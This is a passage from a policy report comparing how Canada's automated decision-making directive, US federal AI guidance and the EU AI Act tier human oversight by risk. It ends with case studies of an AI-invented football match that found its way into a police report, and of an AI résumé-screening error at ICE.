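The levels describe effects on people's rights, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health and economic interests, and on the environment. They also describe how long the effects last and whether they are reversible.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Impact | Reversibility and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term |
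| III | 51–75% | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

The next table shows the main duties at each level in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat supports the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how the government runs itself.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
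|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | None required in individual decisions | None required in individual decisions | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
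| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation of any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

The most important boundary for human checking is between Levels II and III. A system may decide cases without anyone looking at them up to Level II, but a person must decide every case from Level III up.

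In November 2024, the Government of Canada published a draft of its next amendments for consultation, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft extended public notice to Level I and required an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II. It also explained that people take part in quality assurance and can override the system at the lower levels, and review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" at the higher levels. The June 2025 text followed the consultation but differs from the draft.

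Like the AI companies' terms, the 2023 text and the draft don't set a minimum time that reviewers must spend on each case or a minimum share of errors they must catch.

### From answers to a level

Staff complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire, when they start designing a system. They complete it again before the system goes into use, to confirm that the answers match what they built, and publish the second version. They must then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

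According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version of the assessment has 65 questions about risk. Each answer adds points to a raw impact score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

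Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, or what the department has done to manage the risks. A department that gets at least 80% of these points, or 62, has 15% taken off its raw score. Dividing the final score by 169 gives the percentage that determines the level.

A system with a raw score of 95, or 56% of the maximum, is at Level III if it has 61 mitigation points. One more mitigation point lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, which puts it at Level II.

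The "impact" area is closest to what this report calls stakes, since it covers rights, health, money, reversibility and duration. But it makes up only 31% of the maximum score, slightly less than the area on data. A system with the worst possible answers about impact and no points elsewhere would be at Level II. Real systems will also score in other areas, but the hypothetical system would need about 34 more points before a person had to make the final decision. The table of levels suggests that irreversible harm puts a system at Level IV, but in the questionnaire it only adds points to the total.

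Some of the other areas do affect the expected loss. For example, combining data from several sources can make errors more likely, and a leak of personal information is itself a harm. But adding points is a poor substitute for multiplying the chance of an error by the loss it would cause, because a harmless system with complicated data can score as high as a dangerous one with simple data.

### Scoring a system for Employment Insurance

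Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how this works for a real system. The department runs Employment Insurance, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

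To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close cases where the model predicted no change and have officers focus on the rest. The answers scored 30 points.

| Area | What earned the points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Without the system, service wouldn't be timely or efficient | 2 |
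| Decision | The decisions concern social assistance | 1 |
| Impact | Partial automation (2); reversible (1) and brief (1) effects; little or no impact in five areas (5) | 9 |
| Data | Personal information (4) used in decisions about the same people (2); several sources (4); links to other IT systems (4); four smaller items (4) | 18 |
| Total | | 30 |

The maximum was probably 126 points at the time, going by an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. That gives a score of 24%, just inside Level I. The department earned 29 of a probable 46 mitigation points, or 63%, which was too few to qualify for the deduction.

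At Level I, the department could let the system make decisions without direct human involvement. The department didn't need a peer review, a public notice, staff training or special approval. It still had to publish a general explanation and meet the requirements that applied at every level, such as monitoring outcomes and telling people how to challenge a decision.

The department did more than Level I required. Staff check a random sample of the cases the model predicts won't change, though the assessment doesn't give the sample's size. Officers also recalculate a claim if the claimant inquires, but someone who doesn't know their benefit is too low has little reason to inquire.

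The low score for economic impact is hard to justify from the department's explanation. The department wrote that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, and that the worst case is closing a claim that should have led to a higher benefit. If this means that one in ten closed claims should have changed, closing 100,000 would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. The figure could also mean that the model recognises 90% of the claims that wouldn't change, in which case the share of wrong closures is unknown. The questions concern a decision's effect on one person, so it is easy to overlook small losses that add up across many claimants.

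Three more points would have raised the system's score to 26%, which is in Level II. An expert would then have had to review the system, but the model could still have closed claims without an officer.

### Departments grade themselves

The department that wants the system usually answers the assessment questions about it. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as do similar processes in Dubai and Ghana. Staff know their own program well, but they may want to avoid extra reviews and approvals.

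A careful reviewer would have questioned several answers in the Employment Insurance assessment. Staff answered that the clients weren't particularly vulnerable, though people claim these benefits because they have lost their income. They described the system as partial automation that supports officers, although no officer recalculates most of the claims it closes. To justify their answers on reversibility, rights and privacy, they gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog each time.

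Two answers contradict each other. Under risk, staff reported that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four points. Under mitigation, they reported that it uses information in a closed system with no connection to any other, which earned a point for privacy. The extra point didn't affect the level, but the contradiction suggests that nobody compared the two parts closely.

Missing information can also lower a system's impact level, because the Secretariat instructs staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate risk, because a team that hasn't investigated whether an effect is reversible gets the same points as a team that has found that it is. Scoring unknown risks at the maximum would give departments a reason to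 investigate them.

Peer review could catch some of these problems, but a system doesn't get one if its own department scores it at Level I. In response, the 2024 draft had peer reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system. It also required departments to get senior approval of the assessment and, before launch, to send the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements. The Secretariat would monitor how departments apply the rules and publish an annual summary of their reports. For Levels II to IV, the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends involving people from affected groups in consultations on peer review where possible.

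Publishing the assessments is a strength of the scheme because anyone can read the Employment Insurance answers and find the contradiction. By contrast, outsiders can't tell how an insurance company interprets OpenAI's requirement for human review.

### One level for every case

A department assigns a level to each system, so every case the system handles requires the same degree of human involvement. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses a system to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. The department listed the system at Level II in *CIMM* (2023), a reply to Parliament. An applicant hoping to see a dying parent would lose far more from a wrong refusal or a long delay than one planning a week's holiday, but the level is the same for both.

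This saves staff from judging the stakes of each case. But the system still sorts individual applications by how routine or risky they appear, not by what the applicant could lose. According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, the system automatically approves the eligibility of routine applicants. An officer then checks whether they are admissible and makes the final decision.

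That is more human involvement than Level II requires, but the officer doesn't reassess the eligibility of routine applicants. Requiring a person to make the final decision therefore doesn't ensure that a person checks each step leading to it.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the immigration department's assessment and a peer review of the system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited impacts. Applicants were trying to work out from each other's experiences how officers had reached decisions, and they described waiting and uncertainty as harms in themselves. The paper concludes that the assessment doesn't adequately capture those harms. People who post about their visas may have had more trouble than most, so the discussions can't show how common these experiences are. But they do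 show harms that the people who scored the system could easily miss because they weren't waiting for a decision themselves.

Officers can also make a final decision from very little information. Since 2018, the immigration department has used a tool called Chinook, which condenses complex files into simplified views. The same study describes complaints from immigration lawyers that officers sometimes relied on these views instead of reading the full application, and sent generic refusals. An officer who sees only a summary may be unable to tell what it left out.

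### How safeguards can lower the level

The 15% deduction matters most for systems that score just above a threshold. A system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% of the maximum can drop from Level III to Level II, so the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. A system between 76% and about 88% can drop from Level IV to Level III, so the department no longer needs Treasury Board approval.

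Safeguards can justify less checking if they make errors rarer or easier to reverse. But the Employment Insurance questionnaire gave mitigation points for measures such as audit trails, consultations and privacy protections, and none of the points depended on how many errors the system made or how many its reviewers caught. Letting people override the system earned two points, and recording the overrides earned another. Points for allowing human intervention could therefore help a department avoid the requirement that a person make the decision.

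Under the Secretariat's guidance, carrying out the measures that a level requires doesn't change the level by itself. A department must complete a new assessment to change it, and that assessment can count any of those measures that appear among the mitigation questions. The deduction was the same in the earlier version of the questionnaire, which had fewer questions.

The 2024 draft would at least produce more evidence about human checks. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and every human override of the system, and use the findings to correct problems. But as with approval rates in Claude Code, a low number of overrides wouldn't show whether officers had checked carefully.

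### Systems that never get a score

The directive covers much more than modern AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists simple rules, fraud scores, tools that screen job applicants and summaries that officers use to judge eligibility as covered. The directive applies to a system even if it contributes to only one step and an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the rules by calling the software an aid.

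The directive also excludes some systems for reasons unrelated to stakes. It doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency because of the law that created the agency, although the agency's decisions can cost people a lot of money. It also doesn't cover the Canadian Armed Forces or national security systems, though the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they can when they use security systems for administrative decisions. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Chinook, for example, dates from 2018, so the directive would apply only after such a change, even though the guide now lists summaries for officers as in scope.

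Departments don't need to assess systems used for research, drafting or spam filtering, because these systems don't make decisions about clients. This exemption is reasonable for most of them, but a summary that a policy team writes for background reading could end up in an applicant's file.

In November 2025, the government published its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The paper criticises the register for describing the technology but leaving out the judgement, training and handling of uncertainty needed to operate it. The fields it lists include each system's users, developer and data sources, but not its impact level, so a reader can't easily tell which systems should have a published assessment but lack one. The government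 calls the register an early version for gathering feedback and plans to replace it.

### High-impact AI in the United States

The American federal government took a simpler approach in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum has one category, "high-impact AI", instead of Canada's four scored levels. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum also lists uses it presumes are high-impact, somewhat like the lists in the EU's AI Act, but an agency can determine that a particular system with a listed use doesn't qualify.

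For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight suitable for the use. Unlike Canada's directive at Levels III and IV, the memorandum doesn't generally require a person to make the final decision. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements in writing.

The words "principal basis" in the American definition may matter more than the number of levels. Suppose an officer reads an AI summary before refusing a benefit. An American agency could argue that the officer's judgement was the principal basis for the refusal, so the summary isn't high-impact. In Canada, the summary alone would bring the system under the directive.

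## The EU AI Act: high-risk lists, exemptions and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses in advance, whereas Canadian departments score each system separately. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk, however accurate it is, unless an exemption applies. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers private companies as well as public bodies.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, distinguishes four levels of risk. The EU bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that supply them (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers) have duties. Transparency rules apply to some lower-risk systems, and the Act leaves the rest unregulated. Its rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems.

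The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much like p × L in the earlier arithmetic. Legislators judged the risk of each use when they wrote the list, so nobody has to calculate it for an individual system to classify that system. The Commission can add uses that are at least as risky as those already listed. The criteria for additions in the amended text (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) include how many people the harm could affect, whether they can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, and how easy the outcome is to reverse. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

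### Two routes to high-risk status

Under the first route, which is through product safety law, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product before it goes on sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The 2026 amendments clarified that AI used only for purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This part of the test does depend on what would happen if the particular system failed.

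The second route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within these areas count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain which ones. They include AI that prices health insurance for individuals, but not AI that prices car insurance. Scoring someone's credit for a mortgage is also high-risk, but scoring it only for a holiday loan isn't. Assessing a business owner's own credit for a company loan also falls outside the list, although the owner may have as much to lose as a mortgage applicant.

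None of the office worker's four outputs is on the Annex III list. Like Anthropic's policy, the list mostly protects individuals rather than companies that act on bad advice.

A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider classifies the system before selling it, and national authorities can review the classification. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because people can use them for almost anything. Under the draft, a provider that presents a system as suitable for all kinds of work, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as intending those uses too. The European Commission adds that a sentence excluding such uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's marketing promotes them.

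Under the draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so it doesn't by itself take a system off the high-risk list. This could matter for the AI companies' terms described earlier, which allow some decisions about jobs or credit if a person reviews them. A deployer can also take on a provider's responsibilities by giving a system a new high-risk purpose, such as by turning a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants.

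The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission expected to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, so the examples could still change.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the EU published on 24 July 2026, postponed them shortly before the first were due to take effect. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

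| Route | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

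According to the European Commission's draft, older systems must comply with the duties only after a significant change to their design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they don't change.

### Exemptions for procedural and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use when it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it fits any one of four kinds of task listed in the Act, although the quoted wording suggests a test of actual influence. The draft guidelines don't require a separate assessment of how much risk remains.

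| Exempt task | Example that qualifies | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looking for inconsistencies in completed eligibility checks | Proposing outcomes for current cases |
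| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. If one module summarises applications and another uses the summaries to rank applicants, the draft treats them as a single high-risk system.

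Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, much as Canadian departments grade their own systems. They have to document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the documents, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But in the documents, the provider has to explain only the system's purpose, why its use is on the high-risk list, which exemption applies and why the system doesn't profile anyone. The provider doesn't have to report how often the system makes mistakes or how often people follow it.

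### Summarising and ranking the same files

Suppose an office decides whether 1,000 applicants should receive healthcare benefits. Each application includes a medical report, and a case handler makes every final decision. The office could buy a tool that ranks applicants by how likely they are to qualify, or one that summarises their reports.

The ranking tool would be high-risk, even though the case handler can ignore the ranking. The European Commission doesn't consider scoring or ranking a narrow procedural task, and ranking people by their health would probably also count as profiling.

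The summary tool would be exempt. The draft exempts a nearly identical case because the tool only summarises and the case handler "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding. The exemption therefore assumes that a person checks the summary against the original.

Handlers may not have time to read every report. If a handler has 40 cases a day and needs 15 minutes per report, reading them all would take ten hours. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries leave out a diagnosis that should change the decision. Handlers who read every report and notice 90% of these omissions would make two wrong decisions. Handlers who open a report only when its summary looks odd might catch two omissions and make 18 wrong decisions, because a summary with a missing diagnosis can look normal.

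The tool has the same intended purpose in both offices, so its provider could claim the same exemption. But a ranking would be high-risk even if every handler ignored it. The exemption depends on the tool's type of output and intended use, which can be a poor guide to how much it actually influences decisions.

Exempt systems don't have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, which makes this problem worse. The summary tool is exempt partly because a person will check its work, but those requirements then don't oblige its provider to make the check practical or the office to assign a competent person to do it. Canada's directive, by contrast, covers summaries that officers use to judge eligibility.

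In another example, the Commission does consider what happens in practice. A tool that checks job applicants' backgrounds gives each of them a risk score, and a person is supposed to review the results. According to the draft, these scores still heavily influence who advances, since recruiters may exclude applicants before anyone reads their files. The Commission would be more consistent if it treated summaries the same way and asked providers for evidence that people read the originals. This would take more work, particularly before the first customer has used the tool, but a provider could run a trial with some deliberately incomplete summaries.

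### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains a test that depends more on influence. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit score could count as such a decision when a bank, not the credit agency, refused the loan.

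TLT's *SCHUFA case* describes how a bank turned down a woman's loan application because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply to SCHUFA.

The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's description of how banks acted, in which a score that was too low led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

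The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes its warning that treating the score as a "preparatory act" would risk letting people circumvent Article 22. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and the credit agency can explain its score better than the bank can. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling requires the agency, not just the lender, to comply with Article 22.

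The AI Act leads to a similar result for credit scores, since the draft guidelines classify a system that scores individuals for loans as high-risk even when another company uses the score. The two laws could diverge over the medical summaries. Under the Act, the provider assesses whether summarising is a preparatory task, whereas a court following the reasoning in SCHUFA might ask whether case handlers rely so heavily on the summaries that their own decision is a formality. It is unclear whether that ruling extends to a summary without a recommendation, because it concerned a numerical score.

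A test of actual influence has its own problems. A credit agency may not know how its customers use a score, and their habits can change after it designs the system. As with approval rates in Claude Code, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people are deferring to the output. Telling careful case handlers from careless ones would require measuring their catch rate, which neither law requires for classifying a system.

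### What human oversight requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
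- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

This is more specific than the AI companies' terms, which don't define human review. In most cases, however, Article 14 doesn't require a person to check each output or make the final decision, as Canada's directive does at its two highest levels. A deployer could have one person monitor a system that handles hundreds of cases, if that suits the risk. (The GDPR may still restrict decisions that no person is involved in.)

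Unusually, the Act names automation bias, but awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. The 2010 review of experiments described earlier found that neither training nor instructions prevented it. Providers would probably help more by hiding the recommendation until the person has formed a view, or by showing where the system tends to fail. The Act already requires some of the information needed for the second approach, since providers' instructions must state the accuracy they found in testing, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

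The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces on security cameras with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, and the system's logs must identify them. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate or a phone that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

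Requiring two people helps most if they make different mistakes. Suppose each spots 60% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 16% of false matches get past both (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%. If the second person just agrees with the first, the pair still catches only 60%, which is why the word "separately" is important. But even two people who never confer may be misled by the same blurred image or by their shared trust in the system.

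EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Some of the most serious errors happen in this work, since a false match could lead to an arrest. Police who use recordings to identify someone still can't base a decision that legally harms that person solely on the system's output, but a check by one distracted officer could satisfy this requirement.

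Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell people if a system on the Annex III list makes or helps make decisions about them.

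"Support" could be the most useful word in Article 26. A case handler who has eight hours to review 40 medical reports may have the competence, training and authority to overrule the AI, but not enough time to work out when they should. The Act leaves deployers free to organise their staff, and Article 26 doesn't set a maximum number of cases per person.

Public bodies, and companies that provide public services, must also assess how most Annex III systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. So must any deployer that uses AI to assess individuals' credit or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The assessment must identify who could be harmed, describe the human oversight and explain what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. It is the deployer's best opportunity to consider local stakes that the provider couldn't have known about.

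### Legal tiers and the triage of single outputs

The AI Act and the office worker both sort by consequence, but they sort different things, at different times and with different information.

| | AI Act | Triage of single outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What is sorted | A system, by its intended purpose | One output, by how someone will use it |
| Who sorts | Legislators write the list and the provider applies it | The person who receives the output |
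| When | Before the system goes on the market | Before anyone relies on the output |
| Error rate | Doesn't affect the Annex III class, but providers must test and declare accuracy | The user's rough guess, if they consider it at all |
| Catch rate | Doesn't affect the class, and Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum | Usually unknown |

Neither risk classification nor triage of individual outputs is enough alone. The Act classes a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but a recruiter can't use that classification to identify which of today's 300 rankings is wrong. The recruiter could look harder at applicants just below the cut-off, where a small error changes the outcome, and check a random sample of those far below it. The Act requires the employer to assign someone competent to oversee the tool, but much of that person's daily work is still triage.

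The worker can also respond to facts that a list can't include. If a colleague mentions that the board will use a slide figure to approve a factory, the worker can recheck the figure. A provider that classified its spreadsheet assistant a year earlier couldn't have known about the factory.

### The case for a list

A list makes the requirements predictable. A company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants can find out before writing any code that it will have to test the software, document it and design it for human oversight. The result can't change because of a few points on a questionnaire, as it can in Canada.

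Lists also protect people who can't check the output. A job applicant never sees the ranking, can't compare it with other applicants' results and may not learn why they weren't interviewed. Like the insurer in the earlier example, the employer bears little of the loss, but the Act requires oversight whether or not the employer thinks that loss matters.

A list also doesn't depend on whether a tired person is paying attention. In the experiments described earlier, people who knew that more was at stake didn't reliably make better use of AI advice. Legal tiers require part of the work to be done before the provider sells the system.

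The drawback is that many uses are misclassified. Ranking applicants for a two-week summer job gets the same class as ranking them for a career. Bad advice from an AI assistant may cost a company far more than either, yet that use isn't on the list. Under the Act, the Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add or remove uses, but it can only respond to harms that somebody has noticed and connected to AI.

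### Doubts about the human overseer

Classifying a system as high-risk guarantees that someone will be responsible for overseeing it, but not that this person will catch errors. The earlier results from Claude Code's testers and from radiologists give reasons to doubt that they will, though no equivalent figures exist for overseers under the AI Act because the duties haven't started.

McClune (2026) complains in an opinion column for The Next Web, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that nobody has explained how to provide or enforce the required oversight, or who exactly the person is. This is partly unfair, since Articles 14 and 26 describe what the person must be able to do and what qualities they need. But McClune is right that a company could give the role to almost any employee with suitable training. McClune also mentions a report that several contractors OpenAI paid to grade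 AI answers were fired for using AI to do the grading. A company that only counts completed reviews might never notice reviewers doing this.

Some financial supervisors have doubts too. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

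A good argument for this view is that someone who approves 300 AI decisions a day can't change the model, the workload or the escalation rules, but a senior manager can. A manager accountable for the losses might replace a useless approval step with better testing, limits on what the AI may do, and having an expert redo a random sample of decisions from scratch. In Claude Code, an automated classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than people did, so requiring a person at every step may not be the safest use of money.

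Accountability gives the manager a reason to look for errors, but it works only if the errors are eventually discovered and the manager faces consequences for them. A bank will probably notice if its AI approves too many bad loans, because borrowers stop paying. It may never learn which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, since they borrow elsewhere or not at all. Those applicants still need someone who can examine their refusals and reverse them.

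Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires providers to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 14 treats oversight as particularly important for the risks that remain after these measures. This order is sensible, but while providers must test how accurate the system is, Article 14 doesn't require them to test how many of the remaining errors a person catches. The unfinished standards could fill this gap by having providers plant known errors in a trial and publish the share that overseers found, along with how many cases each overseer had to review per hour.

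## Outputs that looked harmless and fed serious decisions

An employer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants knows roughly what the rankings will affect, but with many other AI outputs, nobody knows this at the time. In two cases from 2025, AI output that looked like routine office work affected a serious decision. Police in Birmingham asked an AI assistant about a football club's past matches, and an invented match ended up in a report on whether to ban the club's fans. In the United States, an AI tool sorted job applications to an immigration agency, and some recruits missed training they needed.

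### A match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv with no away fans in the stadium. Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group had decided three weeks earlier to ban them. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, identifies advice from West Midlands Police as the main reason for that decision.

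Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, explained in a letter to the committee where the false match came from. The table combines this account with the findings of the MPs and the police inspectorate.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research when Maccabi last played in the UK, and emailed the result to the silver commander, who ran tactics |
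| 17 September | The intelligence manager repeated the result at the first meeting of the gold group, which set strategy |
| 10 October | The gold commander sent the advisory group a letter with false claims about Maccabi fans in Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The advisory group decided to ban away fans |
| 24 October | The group considered the ban afresh, using a written police report that cited the false match |

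In early September, the question probably looked minor. The force knew the match was causing tension, but it was still planning for away fans to attend, and their last visit to Britain was background information. Seven weeks later, the answer was in a report the group would use to decide whether to keep the ban.

The police report claimed that Maccabi had played West Ham United in London on 9 November 2023, a month after the war in Gaza began. A real match at that time would have been a useful precedent. Lord Mann, the government's antisemitism adviser, told the House of Commons committee that someone would then have asked London's Metropolitan Police how the fans had behaved. One phone call would have exposed the error, but Guildford told MPs he believed nobody had called because the match was irrelevant. He didn't explain why the report had included it.

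Several people could have checked the match, including the intelligence manager, the silver commander and everyone who reviewed the report. The force also had a procedure for validating intelligence, but *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that some of the report's material bypassed it, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation took no part in preparing the report.

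Tracing the error's source took even longer. On 1 December, Guildford told MPs it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January, he blamed a Google search and said the force didn't use AI. By then, other people in the force knew about Copilot, and one of them told inspectors the match was "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote that he learned this on 9 January, four months after the search.

### How much the AI error contributed

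The false match probably had little to do with the original ban. Cooke, who was chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed recordings of the two meetings that led to the ban and found the police hadn't mentioned the match at either. He still thought it would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The group also had the false match in front of it on 24 October, when it could have changed its decision.

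The IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, says the 24 October report "underpinned the decision" to ban the fans. But the group had first decided on the ban eight days earlier, so the report could only have underpinned the decision to keep it.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only the match to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee later found that some of the claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024, also came from Copilot, and that the letter of 10 October included information from an AI search. The Amsterdam claims matter much more than the error Cooke traced, because the force's view of events there was the "tipping point" for recommending a ban. The committee relied on confidential evidence, so outsiders can't tell exactly which claims came from AI.

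People also made serious errors without AI:

- The report claimed that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, a figure that Guildford called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told inspectors it was 1,200.
- An officer discarded handwritten notes of a crucial meeting with the Dutch police.
- The force apparently didn't ask police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently.
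- It didn't consult local Jewish representatives until after it had recommended the ban.
- The advisory group didn't challenge the police enough, even though events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

Cooke and the committee both concluded that the police had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what you already believe. A correct answer from Copilot about Maccabi's last visit wouldn't have changed that. But confirmation bias makes false AI claims more dangerous, because people have less reason to question a claim that fits their view.

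The false match did most of its damage after people found out about it. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* describes it as one detail in a larger dossier, but one that helped undermine the decision and damage confidence in the force. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who announced his retirement two days later. Anyone can understand that a football match was made up, while working out what happened in Amsterdam takes a lot of reading. Even a minor fact in an important document therefore has high stakes, because getting it wrong can damage the credibility of the rest.

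The Jewish Chronicle reported that Guildford's temporary successor stopped the force from using Copilot "until further notice" and announced new training. In August 2026, the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

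### Recruits whom an AI tool mistook for police officers

The American case is less certain because it comes from two unnamed officials who spoke to NBC News for *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices*, published in January 2026. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people in the country illegally, was trying to add 10,000 officers. It used an AI tool to scan résumés for applicants with law enforcement experience.

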